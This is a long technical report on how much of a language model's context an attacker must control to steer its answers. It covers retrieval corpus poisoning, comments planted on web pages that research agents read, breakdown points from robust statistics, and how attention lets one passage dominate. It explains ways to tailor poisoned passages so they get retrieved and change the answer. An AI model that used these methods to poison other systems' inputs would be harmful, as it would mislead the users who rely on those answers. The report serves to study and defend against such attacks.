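# How much of a language model's context an attacker must control to steer its answer

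## How outside text reaches a model and what an attacker can control

A language model's context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, distinguishes context from the far larger body of text that trained the model. Besides the user's question, Anthropic counts as context the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), every earlier message, documents and images, the results of any tools the model has called, and the descriptions of those tools. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) come to about 500 pages, and Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens.

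People unknown to both the user and the developer may have written most of those pages. An attacker is someone who writes or changes part of the context to change the answer, and the attacker's share is the part they control. Measuring that share requires dividing the context into items, which are separable pieces such as a passage, a search result or a worked example. Each item has a source, the party or original observation it derives from. Several items can share a source, so three newspapers that reprint the same agency report give the model three items but only one source.

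### One question through a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a corpus for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. For example, a user might ask for the name of the highest mountain, a question used in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence for such systems. The corpus can be very large. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of attacks on RAG, used one containing 2,681,468 texts.

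A component called the retriever turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for every passage. Then it scores each passage T against the question q,

S(q, T) = Sim(f(q), g(T)),

where f and g are the two encoders (often a single one) and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The k passages with the highest scores go forward. The software joins the instruction i, the question and these passages end to end, and the model's answer is

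r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ),

with ⊕ for joining text. If the passages say that Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, so will the answer, most likely. If one of them says Mount Fuji, the model has a conflict to resolve, and the formula contains no rule for resolving it.

The instruction matters because it commonly tells the model to rely on the passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Without any passages, and with permission to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. It was then given three true but off-topic passages and instructed to answer only from the supplied text, or else report that the information was insufficient. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. The test covered one compressed model and 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous things, so the effect may be less than total with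 larger models or looser instructions. It still shows why a false passage can matter even when the model could answer correctly without it.

Outside text can also enter the context through demonstrations, which are worked examples a developer provides for the model to imitate, such as a batch of customer emails with the right label beside each. An agent, a program that prompts a model repeatedly and carries out the actions it selects, puts the result of each action into the next prompt, so an email, a database row or the output of a program becomes context too. Research agents add text from web searches, and nobody vets the open web the way a company can vet its own document store. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran three open research agents on 176 questions and found that they retrieved between 5.9 and 28.4 different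 web addresses per question on average.

### Three attackers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term "resource control" to mean the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model reads while running. The term comes from its taxonomy of attacks on AI. An attacker with resource control does not change the model, its instructions or the user's question, but the material the attacker can change can still vary a good deal.

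An attacker can add items to the corpus. In the study by Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then inserts five texts without being able to read the rest of the corpus or query the model. A poisoned item, one whose content the attacker wrote or altered, could enter through a hostile website or Wikipedia. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. An added passage that reaches the top k pushes out the passage that ranked last.

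Another kind of attacker has access to a cache or document store and rewrites retrieved passages before they reach the prompt. Xiang and colleagues rightly distinguish this from adding passages, since a rewriter can target the best evidence, while an added passage only displaces the weakest. But the rewriting can fail. Fasolino used automatic rules to falsify passages, and the rule that changed numbers altered all three retrieved passages in just 6% of the cases where it should have, because most of the sentences contained no suitable number. An earlier version of the study had scored results by the amount of corruption requested. Its supposedly clean baseline contained one altered passage, and Fasolino withdrew the ranking of attack types based on those figures. An attacker's share of the context must therefore be measured by the altered text that actually reached the prompt.

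Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no page and adds a comment to someone else's. A popular Reddit thread already ranks well in searches, so a comment there benefits from a ranking that a new website would have to build up. The comment also shares a URL with honest text, so a count of poisoned items would include the whole thread, even though the attacker may have written only one sentence of it.

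### Why "how much" needs a unit

In the mountain example, suppose the corpus has one million passages and an attacker adds a 40-word passage that names Mount Fuji. The retriever ranks it among the top ten passages, which total 2,000 words. Of the other nine, three come from one encyclopedia and six from six separate websites, so the ten passages come from eight sources, including the attacker.

| Unit | Attacker's part | Total | Share |
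|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages in the corpus | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Retrieved passages | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Words in those passages | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Sources behind those passages | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |

All four percentages describe the same attack, but they can change independently. A longer text would raise the share of words and leave the other rows unchanged. Two more copies in the top ten, posted under the same name, would triple the share of passages without adding a source.

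The attacker's share of the corpus is the most striking figure but usually the least informative. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five documents aimed at a single question to a collection of 5,183 scientific documents. These made up 0.10% of the total, yet all five ranked in the top ten under BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words. The researchers then added five documents for each of 300 questions at once. Poisoned documents now made up 22.45% of the corpus, more than two hundred times the earlier share, but they held only 6.2 of the top ten places on average, because most were aimed at other questions and ranked far from the top for any given one. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point, noting that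 practical systems pass on a small, fixed number of documents, so more poison elsewhere in the corpus need not change what the model receives.

An attacker's share of the words in a retrieved item depends as much on whether the developer gives the model extracts or full pages as on what the attacker does. Many research agents receive only the short extract that a search engine shows under each result, about 25 words. When Zhang and colleagues appended 13 words to such an extract, those words made up roughly a third of the item. When they instead appended a passage to the full text of a Reddit thread, it made up at most 4%. Developers probably don't consider this effect when they choose between extracts and full pages.

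### Getting in, and then changing the answer

A poisoned item must meet two conditions described by Zou and colleagues. The retrieval condition is that the item ranks among the top k for the question. The generation condition is that, once retrieved, it leads the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which doesn't contain the attacker's answer.

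For research agents, Zhang and colleagues write the relation as a product. Let E be the event that the altered page reaches the agent and M the event that the final report mentions whatever the attacker is promoting. They never observed M without E, so

Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E].

When one page was altered, an agent called Co-STORM retrieved it in 60.6% of runs. About half of those runs produced a mention, for an overall rate of 30.7%. The overall rate alone might make the model seem more resistant to the attack than it was, because the model never received the altered page in about four runs out of ten.

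A retriever keeps out hostile text that isn't tailored for retrieval, but it is a weak obstacle to attackers who can guess what people will ask. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues report that untailored hostile text never surfaced for natural questions in any of eleven standard collections. Most earlier tests of hidden instructions had skipped this step by placing the text directly in the context. Tailored text was retrieved far more often, both in their experiments and in those of Sung and colleagues, where the attacker needed only part of the question. When Sung and colleagues built five documents around a random fifth of a long question's significant words, at least one reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With two fifths of the words, the figure was 89.5%.

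Poisoned documents that reach the context may still share it with accurate ones. In the experiment where five poisoned documents filled half of the top ten, the proportion of questions with at least one relevant document still in the list fell only from 80% to 74%, so the model usually had both true and false evidence. Studies that place the poisoned items by hand measure how the model handles such a mixture but not how the mixture arises.

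### Steering and degrading

In this report, an attacker steers an answer by changing it to one they chose, and degrades it if they only make it wrong or useless. NIST similarly distinguishes integrity attacks, which change a system's output to serve an adversary's objectives, from availability attacks, which stop the system from serving its users. The two distinctions match only loosely, because an arbitrary wrong answer falls under integrity in NIST's scheme but counts as degrading here.

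The gap between the two can be wide. In Fasolino's tests, 72.0% of previously correct answers were no longer correct when all three retrieved passages had been falsified. Yet only 15.2% of all responses in that condition repeated a planted value, and 62.9% did not commit to an answer. Across the study, more than half of the responses that repeated a planted value also said the context was insufficient. However, the edits followed mechanical rules that did not target a particular answer. An attacker whose passages all agree on one falsehood would likely steer the answer far more often.

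For a question with one right answer, steering the model to a false one also degrades the answer, so degrading it never requires control of a larger share of the context than steering it does. But a report recommending restaurants may be sound in every other respect and still include one that the attacker invented, which is what the attacker in the study by Zhang and colleagues wants. Xiang and colleagues define robustness as a guaranteed minimum quality score for the answer, whatever the poisoned passages contain. That guarantee excludes a false answer to a factual question, but it may not exclude an invented restaurant if including one doesn't lower the score.

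### Is there a safe share?

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) holds that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This can be fewer than half of the retrieved texts. If only two of ten passages contain the correct answer, three poisoned ones would meet this condition. Xiang and colleagues warn that a single bad passage can be enough to take over a response, but they consider a broader class of attacks, including passages that carry instructions as well as false statements.

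They also argue that no defence can reliably work unless the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones, because even a careful person could not otherwise recover the truth from the passages alone. This assumes that the reader has no reliable prior knowledge and cannot trust rankings or dates, which an attacker may manipulate. There is a wide range between a single malicious passage and that limit. For ordinary data, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. The corresponding question for a language model is whether there is a share of passages, words or sources below which an attacker cannot succeed, and whether that threshold depends on the attacker's skill, the retriever, the model, the rule that combines the evidence, or how many honest people have written about the subject.

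## Breakdown points and what they mean for a model's context

Suppose seven customers rate a product 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, on a form that accepts any number. The mean and the median are both 5. If someone changes one of the 6s to 1000, the mean jumps to 147, but the median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, is still 5. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest values before averaging also stays at 5, because it drops the 1000. It fails when both 6s become 1000, because it drops only one of them.

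| Ratings changed to 1000 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One 6 | 147 | 5 | 5 |
| Both 6s | 289 | 203.8 | 5 |
| Both 6s and two 5s | 573.3 | 601.8 | 1000 |

The median fails only when at least four of the seven ratings are bad. With three bad ratings, it stays within the range of the four honest ones, however extreme the bad ones are. With four, an attacker can set it to any value.

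### The definition

The breakdown point expresses each of these counts as a share of the data: 1/7 for the mean, 2/7 for this trimmed mean and 4/7 for the median. The statistician Frank Hampel devised the idea in a 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He already had a way to approximate the effect of very small amounts of bad data, and he wanted to know how far that approximation would hold, as he recalled in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005). His rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable a little beyond half of it.

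For a sample x of n values and an estimate T, the usual definition is

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞},

where the supremum, the largest possible change, runs over every sample x′ that differs from x in at most k values. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit this version to David Donoho and Peter Huber (1983). Some authors count the largest number of bad values that an estimate survives instead of the smallest number that ruins it. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, follows that convention, which gives 0 for the mean and 3/7 for the median of seven values.

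Huber's name is also attached to a model of where bad data come from. In his contamination model, the observed distribution is

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH,

where F₀ is the distribution of good data and H can be anything at all. Each observation is bad with probability ε, so the number of bad ones varies by chance. If ε is 0.2, there is about a 3.3% chance that at least four of seven ratings are bad and the median fails. An attacker who has placed exactly two passages in a context fits the Donoho–Huber definition better, because it fixes the number of bad values and then assumes the worst about which ones they are and what they contain.

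An estimate can go wrong well before it reaches its breakdown point. Huber compared the breakdown point to the size of disturbance that brings down a bridge, which can sway a good deal before then. For normally distributed data under the contamination model, *Short course on robust statistics* derives the greatest shift in the median as Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where ε is the share of bad data and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The greatest shift is 0.14 standard deviations when 10% of the data are bad and 0.97 when 40% are, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

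If an attacker changes both 4s in the ratings to 1000, the median rises from 5 to 6. A shopper who buys only products with a median of at least 6 will now buy this one. Changing two ratings was enough to change the decision, even though it takes four to break the median. A language model's answer is more like the shopper's decision than like the median, since a modest shift in the evidence can change it.

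### From runaway numbers to changed answers

Taken literally, the definition would count every model as unbreakable, because no answer to "What is the highest mountain?" is infinitely far from Everest. Statisticians have met this problem with numbers too. Davies and Gather construct an estimate capped at plus or minus n, the number of observations. Its breakdown point is 1, because no data can push it past the cap. In a comment printed with the paper, Marc Genton and André Lucas object that a single huge outlier pins this estimate to the cap, where it no longer carries information about the good data, so they count it as broken.

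Genton had taken a similar view in *Breakdown-point for Spatially and Temporally Correlated Observations* (2003), which informally describes breakdown as the point where a procedure stops conveying useful information about the true model. This definition suits text well, because a language model that reports "insufficient information" whenever it receives one hostile passage has not given a false answer, but the attacker has still made it useless. Davies and Gather warn that extensions of the breakdown point beyond a few standard statistical problems have not won general acceptance. Hampel was more relaxed, writing that "different needs require different definitions".

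For a language model, the natural replacement for an infinite error is a change of answer. Let A be the aggregator, meaning any rule that combines the items, including the model itself. Suppose that A answers question q correctly from an honest context. The breakdown number for degrading is

d(q) = min{m : some content for m attacker items makes the answer wrong or useless},

and the breakdown number for steering to a chosen answer t is

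s(q, t) = min{m : some content for m attacker items makes the answer t}.

If t is false, d(q) is never larger than s(q, t). Because a model's output is often partly random, the definition also needs a threshold, such as the answer changing in more than half of runs. Xiang and colleagues mostly avoid this issue by always taking the model's most likely next word.

The breakdown number depends on whether the attacker adds items or alters them. Suppose an aggregator picks the mountain named by the most passages and settles ties in favour of Everest. Of ten honest passages, six name Everest, one mistakenly names K2 and three name no mountain. The three that name no mountain rank last, just below some of the Everest passages.

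| What the attacker can do | Items needed to steer to Mount Fuji | Items needed to degrade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alter any of the ten | 4 | 3 |
| Add items, pushing out the lowest-ranked | 5 | 5 |
| Add items, pushing out none | 7 | 6 |

Altering an Everest passage changes the margin by two votes, because Everest loses one and a rival gains one. Added passages first replace the three that name no mountain, which leaves Everest's vote count unchanged. If the list can grow, the attacker must outvote all six Everest passages, which takes seven added passages, or 41% of the resulting seventeen. The honest mistake about K2 helps an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, because K2 starts with one vote and Mount Fuji with none.

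All of these numbers are specific to one question and one set of passages. Breakdown points in statistics also depend on the sample, as *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) shows with the median absolute deviation, which measures spread by the median distance from the median. When all eleven values in a sample are different, its breakdown point is 5/11. In the paper's example, five of the eleven values are 1.3, and the breakdown point is only 1/11 because changing one other value to 1.3 makes the measured spread zero, which by convention counts as breakdown.

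Retrieved passages vary at least as much. Xiang and colleagues note that the number of useful honest passages differs from question to question, so an attacker with a fixed number of passages may be able to change the answer to one question but not another. A single breakdown point for the model would hide this variation. It is more informative to report, for each m, the share of questions whose breakdown number is larger than m.

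Experiments can only put an upper bound on that share. If an attack with two items succeeds, the breakdown number is at most two, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better-written pair might have worked. Xiang and colleagues make this point about defences, many of which looked strong until someone designed an attack against them.

### Why one half is the limit

Davies and Gather's 2007 paper also contains a short proof that no estimate that shifts with its data can have a higher breakdown point than the median. The proof starts with an even number of values and adds a huge amount M to half of them. Subtracting M from every value in this sample gives a second sample, in which the half that had moved returns to its original place and the other half moves down by M. Each sample still contains half of the original data. Since the second is the first shifted by M, their estimates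 must differ by M, so they cannot both be close to the estimate for the original data.

The same argument works for text if we swap names instead of shifting numbers. Suppose Everest is the highest mountain, five honest sources name it, and an attacker's five sources name Mount Fuji. Now suppose Mount Fuji is the highest, five honest sources name it, and the attacker's five name Everest. The model receives the same ten passages in both cases. If it answers "Everest" with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first case and at most 1 − p in the second, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both cases. This limit applies to a person, a vote or a model of any ability.

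The argument requires the aggregator to follow its sources. An aggregator that always answers "Everest" has no breakdown number, since no passage can change its answer, but it is useless for learning from the passages. Davies and Gather point out that an estimate that always returns zero is unbreakable in the same way, and argue that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among estimates that move with their data. Hampel did not consider this requirement essential to the general theory, though he agreed that it often makes the mathematics much simpler.

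The argument also assumes that the model has no prior knowledge. Davies and Gather observe that knowing the possible range of a numerical answer in advance can raise the breakdown point to 1. With text, prior knowledge works rather like extra sources. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1000 to 1 for Everest over Mount Fuji and treats each passage as an independent report that is right nine times in ten. Each passage then multiplies the odds by nine in favour of the mountain it names. Fuji would need four more passages than Everest to overcome the starting odds, because three more would shift them by a factor of only 729, while four more would shift them by 6,561. Against five honest sources, the attacker would therefore need nine, or 64% of the total. But the same model would also need several agreeing passages before it accepted a true but surprising change, and users often turn to retrieval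 to learn about such changes.

Another assumption is that the attacker can imitate whatever an honest source could write. This fails when the truth comes with evidence that a liar cannot produce. For example, one source can prove that a large number is not prime by giving two smaller numbers that multiply to it, even if many other sources say it is prime. Most factual passages cannot be checked this way.

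Finally, the argument treats all sources as equally trustworthy. If sources carry different trust weights, the limit becomes half of the total weight. Suppose the model knows the weights and nothing else about who might be dishonest. If two groups each hold half of the weight, either could belong to the attacker, and the model again cannot tell which. If the attacker holds less than half and every honest source gives the right answer, a weighted vote is always correct.

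An attacker with half of the trust weight may control far more or far less than half of the sources. If five sources have weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, an attacker can steer the answer by controlling only the most trusted source, which holds five ninths of the weight, but not by controlling the other four. Trust weights help only as far as they match the sources' honesty, and they make a highly trusted source a better target. Any count of sources also depends on knowing which ones are separate.

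Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study a version in which the analyst knows how likely each observation is to be bad. Estimation is impossible in general if that probability is at least one half for every observation. A small number of fully trusted observations can rescue it, even if most of the others are bad. When all values lie within a distance r of zero, the smallest achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

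r² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of observations with a corruption probability of at most t. Suppose there are 100 observations with a probability of 5% and 10,000 with a probability of 40%. Using only the first 100 gives 0.0125 inside the brackets, and using all of them gives about 0.16. The sensible choice is to discard 99% of the data. A developer who adds hundreds of anonymous web pages to a few well-vetted documents may similarly gain nothing, although the developer will rarely know the corruption rates even roughly.

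### Limiting what each source can do

Many aggregators have breakdown points far below the maximum of one-half. To get near that maximum, an aggregator has to limit how much any one source can change the result.

Suppose an aggregator gives every candidate answer a score and picks the highest. Suppose also that rewriting one source can raise or lower any score by at most B, whatever the other sources contain. An attacker who rewrites m sources can then lower the leader's score by at most mB and raise a rival's by at most mB. The margin, the lead of the winner over the runner-up, shrinks by no more than 2mB, so the answer is safe if

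margin > 2mB.

In the mountain example, each passage has one vote, so B is 1. Everest leads K2 by five votes. Two altered passages can reduce that lead by at most four, and three are enough to change the answer, as the table shows. If the attacker can only add votes, each of the attacker's passages shrinks the margin by B instead of 2B. Certified voting schemes for language models rely on this kind of inequality.

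A seemingly harmless change in how the passages' probabilities are combined can remove the limit. Suppose a model reads ten passages one at a time and gives a probability for each of two answers. From each of nine honest passages, it gives Everest 0.9 and Mount Fuji 0.1. From the attacker's passage, it gives Everest one in a trillion and Fuji nearly 1. Averaging the probabilities gives Everest 0.81 and Fuji 0.19. Multiplying them, which is the standard way to combine independent evidence, makes Fuji about 2,600 times as likely as Everest. Averaging limits each passage to a tenth of the total, but with multiplication a near-zero probability from a single passage can rule out an answer.

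Statisticians found the same divide between estimates that limit the pull of a single observation and those that don't. *Short course on robust statistics* calculates the effect of adding a tiny amount of data at a point x. For the mean, the effect grows in proportion to x's distance from the mean, while for the median its size is the same however far away x is. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, analysed estimates that minimize the sum of a penalty for each observation. If the penalty is symmetric, and an observation's pull on the fit never decreases with distance but has an upper limit, the breakdown point is one half. Li and Vidyashankar (2025), in *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models*, found that the standard method for fitting a blend of several populations has no such limit, so one extreme observation can drive the fit and the breakdown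 point is essentially zero. Setting a minimum size for each population did not help, because it did not limit the pull of individual observations.

A limit on a passage's influence is useful only if it is small compared with the margin. A language model's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so every passage has bounded influence, but if the model reads all the passages together, that fact alone gives only a B of 1. The margin between two answers can't exceed 1 either, so the inequality never guarantees safety against even one poisoned passage. Xiang and colleagues get a more useful bound by computing probabilities from separate groups of passages, so that the uncorrupted groups can build up a lead too large for one corrupted group to erase. When a model reads everything in a single prompt, one passage can also change how the model uses the others, which makes a smaller B hard to prove.

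Training can still improve a network's resistance without such a proof. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, measured breakdown points for neural networks that estimate the parameters of statistical models from data. When they mixed extreme values into the training data, the effect of an outlier became bounded and the breakdown point rose substantially, but the networks lost some accuracy or efficiency on clean data. The inputs were numbers and the contamination was random. An attacker who writes persuasive text is a harder case, but the result suggests that a network's breakdown point depends partly on its training data.

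### How well the analogy holds

Statistical theory often treats good observations as independent draws from one distribution, but honest documents don't fit that assumption. A retriever picks them for their resemblance to the question, and their writers read one another. Genton and Lucas show that dependence can greatly lower an estimator's breakdown point. In ordinary regression, an estimator called least median of squares can withstand nearly 50% bad data. When they applied it to a time series in which each value depends on the one before, it broke down at 22.1%, partly because each bad value spoils two consecutive pairs. Another estimator, deepest regression, kept its breakdown point of 50% on the same problem, so the loss depended on both the estimator and the data.

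A breakdown number remains well defined when documents depend on each other, because it concerns the passages in the context. But that dependence makes it doubtful that most sources are right just because most are honest. If six honest websites took a wrong date from the same encyclopedia, the model could give the wrong answer without any attacker.

In many contexts, most passages don't contain the answer. Suppose only u of the h honest passages are useful. An attacker can then create the two identical-looking worlds with u passages, a share of only u/(h + u). If nine passages are honest and one of them has the answer, a single poisoned passage, 10% of the context, is enough to rule out any guarantee. That is why Xiang and colleagues count only the useful honest passages against the malicious ones. Irrelevant passages are less of a problem in principle than malicious ones, which an attacker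 can make as convincing as the useful ones. Davies and Gather note that one may be able to find a few points close to a straight line even when 99% of the data is noise. Random noise doesn't form a second, equally convincing line.

The one-half limit also applies only when the aggregator must choose one answer over the others. If it lists every restaurant that any source recommends, the breakdown number for inserting an invented restaurant is one, even with a hundred honest sources, because the invented restaurant doesn't have to displace any other.

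The attacker's choice of question is perhaps the largest departure from Huber's model, in which bad data arrive at random. Suppose that 95 of 100 questions have a breakdown number of five and the other five have a breakdown number of one. The average is 4.8, and an attacker who can place one item in the context will fail on a randomly chosen question 95% of the time. But the same attacker can succeed every time if they know which five questions are weak and don't mind which of them they target.

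## Why a single item can dominate: attention and learning from examples

When a question has a breakdown number of one, a single item can override everything else in the context. This is partly because of attention, the operation that a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) uses to combine information from different places in its context. Attention computes a weighted average whose weights depend on the content, so whoever writes an item affects both what it contributes and how much weight it gets.

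### The weight of a few high-scoring items

For each position in the text, the network computes a query vector q. For every token i that it can draw on, it computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. As Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, each token's score is eᵢ = q · kᵢ, and the output is

y = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).

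The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each unit that performs this calculation is called an attention head, and a model has many heads in each of its many layers.

Suppose that a head averages n items, of which the attacker controls m. Every honest item has a score of s, and every attacker item has a score of s + Δ. The attacker's total weight is

m·e^(s+Δ) / (m·e^(s+Δ) + (n − m)·e^s) = m·e^Δ / (m·e^Δ + n − m).

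The common factor e^s cancels, so only the gap Δ matters. One attacker item among 100 has 1% of the weight when Δ is 0 and about 60% when Δ is 5, because it then counts as much as e⁵, or about 148, honest items. A single item among n reaches half the weight when e^Δ = n − 1, or Δ = ln(n − 1).

| Items in total | Gap one item needs for half the weight | Its weight at a gap of 5 | Its weight at a gap of 10 |
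|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4.6 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.01% | 2% |

Honest text dilutes an attacker whose gap is fixed. But the required gap grows only logarithmically, so an attacker can cancel a tenfold increase in honest text by raising the score by another 2.3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derive the same logarithmic law for how far a relevant token must stand out to keep its weight as irrelevant text accumulates. The law applies equally to honest text, so a correct passage that closely fits the question can dominate too.

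In a real model the head averages tokens, so a longer passage has more tokens that can receive weight. If each word is one token, the 40-word passage about Mount Fuji in a 2,000-word context gets half the weight at a gap of only 3.9. At a gap of 5 it gets 75%, although it makes up 2% of the words.

### How large the gaps get

Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two small open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and measured the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores in each head. The spread averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74. In a head with a spread of 5.69, one token among 4,000 can receive at most 7% of the attention weight, but 40 tokens can together receive as much as 75%. In a head with a spread of 14.78, a single token can receive nearly all of it. The code contained no hostile text,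 and such text might produce larger spreads.

They also prove that, in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, attention scores stay within fixed limits regardless of context length. If δ is the largest possible difference between scores, no token's weight in a context of n tokens can exceed e^δ/n, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the context grows. Enough honest text would therefore dilute any fixed number of attacker tokens, but the amount needed can be very large. If δ is 14.78, the context would need about 2.6 million tokens before a single top-scoring token had to fall below half the total weight.

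Some developers counteract this dilution because it also hides relevant passages in long documents. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods, including one from the Qwen models, that multiply the scores by a factor that grows with context length. If the factor is γ·ln n, an item with an original gap of Δ counts as much as n^(γΔ) honest items. As n grows, the item's weight still falls towards 0 if γΔ is below 1, but rises towards 1 if γΔ is above 1. At γΔ = 1.2, for example, one item has 72% of the weight among 100 items and 86% among 10,000, so adding honest text with ordinary scores increases the attacker's influence.

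Chen and colleagues find that a factor proportional to log n marks the boundary between attention that spreads over all tokens and attention that concentrates on one. Other analyses give different rates, which Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace to different assumptions about how many competing tokens score close to the maximum. That number also matters to an attacker, because honest passages that score near the maximum take far more weight from the attacker's text than the same amount of loosely related text does.

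Sparse attention removes dilution in another way. The α-entmax function gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so if k tokens share the top score, each keeps a weight of about 1/k however long the context becomes. If the attacker's token is one of the k, adding low-scoring honest text does not change its weight.

### Why training favours a few tokens

Training can produce this concentration even when the task doesn't call for it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies a simplified model in which training adjusts the attention scores and the value vectors together. A token whose value is slightly more useful than average gains attention weight. The extra weight makes training improve its value faster, which increases its weight further. For the logistic loss, a standard objective for classification, the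 paper proves that one token's weight tends to 1 and all the others to 0. For regression, where the target is a number, the concentration is only partial, because the pressure to concentrate fades as the fit improves.

They trained classifiers on sequences in which every token indicated the right label, so a model could have spread its attention evenly and still been right. In a model with one layer and one head, an attacker could often reverse the prediction by changing a single token. The effect gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. A comparison of two language models with 7 billion parameters, trained with the same amount of compute, also found that attention was much more concentrated in the one that used softmax than in the one that used a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently.

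Adding attention heads doesn't stop one item from dominating if all the heads attend to it. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive, using mostly numbers close to zero. The main model had 12 layers with 8 heads each. When a test sequence included the number 70, the model put virtually all its attention on it and answered as if the other numbers weren't there, even though it could classify them correctly one at a time. In these models a large number produces a large vector, which is probably why many heads attend to it.

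Naim and colleagues suggest that a gap of about 4 puts nearly all the weight on the top item. This holds for short lists, since the top item among five gets at least 93% of the weight, but among 100 items its guaranteed minimum is only about 36%. The researchers also attribute the failure to architecture rather than scale. Yet when they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on the task, it handled large numbers, though not longer sequences, so training can evidently correct part of the problem.

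### What a single head leaves out

Attention limits one thing that the ordinary mean does not. If the attacker's items have total weight w, the output is

y = (1 − w)h + wa,

where h is the weighted average of the honest values and a is that of the attacker's. The attacker therefore shifts the output by w(a − h). Transformers commonly normalize their internal vectors, which limits their length. If no value vector is longer than R, the shift is at most 2Rw. The mean of the seven product ratings broke down because one rating could be arbitrarily large while its weight stayed at a seventh. In attention the values have limits, and the danger is that the weight can approach 1.

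However, a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large influence. Many heads place most of their weight on the first token of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Varre and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that this pattern turns a head off when its output wouldn't be useful. Attention maps alone are therefore poor evidence that an item determined the answer.

The derivation also assumes that the honest scores are fixed, which is realistic only in the first layer. In most language models each token can draw on the tokens before it, so a hostile passage can alter how the next layer represents every honest passage that follows. This could help the attacker by lowering the honest scores, or hurt the attacker if later layers detect the contradiction. The formula shows how one item can dominate an attention head, but whether the answer changes depends on the rest of the network,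 and finding that out requires either a simpler model or an experiment.

### One example can force any prediction

Researchers can study learning from examples by training small models on problems with known answers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues give a model demonstrations, each pairing an input vector with a label. A hidden linear rule produces the labels, and the model has to predict the label of a new input.

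Their theorem concerns a linear transformer with one layer, which omits softmax. Earlier research had shown that training such a model on regression problems makes it imitate one step of gradient descent, the procedure that improves a fit by small corrections. Its prediction has the form

ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀAx),

where A is a matrix fixed by training. Each demonstration contributes its label multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on any label. A label can be any number, so an attacker who controls one of them can make the sum come out at any value, unless the factor happens to be exactly zero.

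By the theorem, this works at every stage of training, for any demonstrations and any target prediction, with probability 1. The attacker replaces one demonstration and can disguise the replacement in two ways. It can have an ordinary random input, with only the label chosen for the attack, or any nonzero label, with only the input chosen. The attacker must know the model, the other demonstrations and the new input. The theorem covers replacing a demonstration, while the paper's prose describes adding one, but the same reasoning applies to both because the prediction is a sum.

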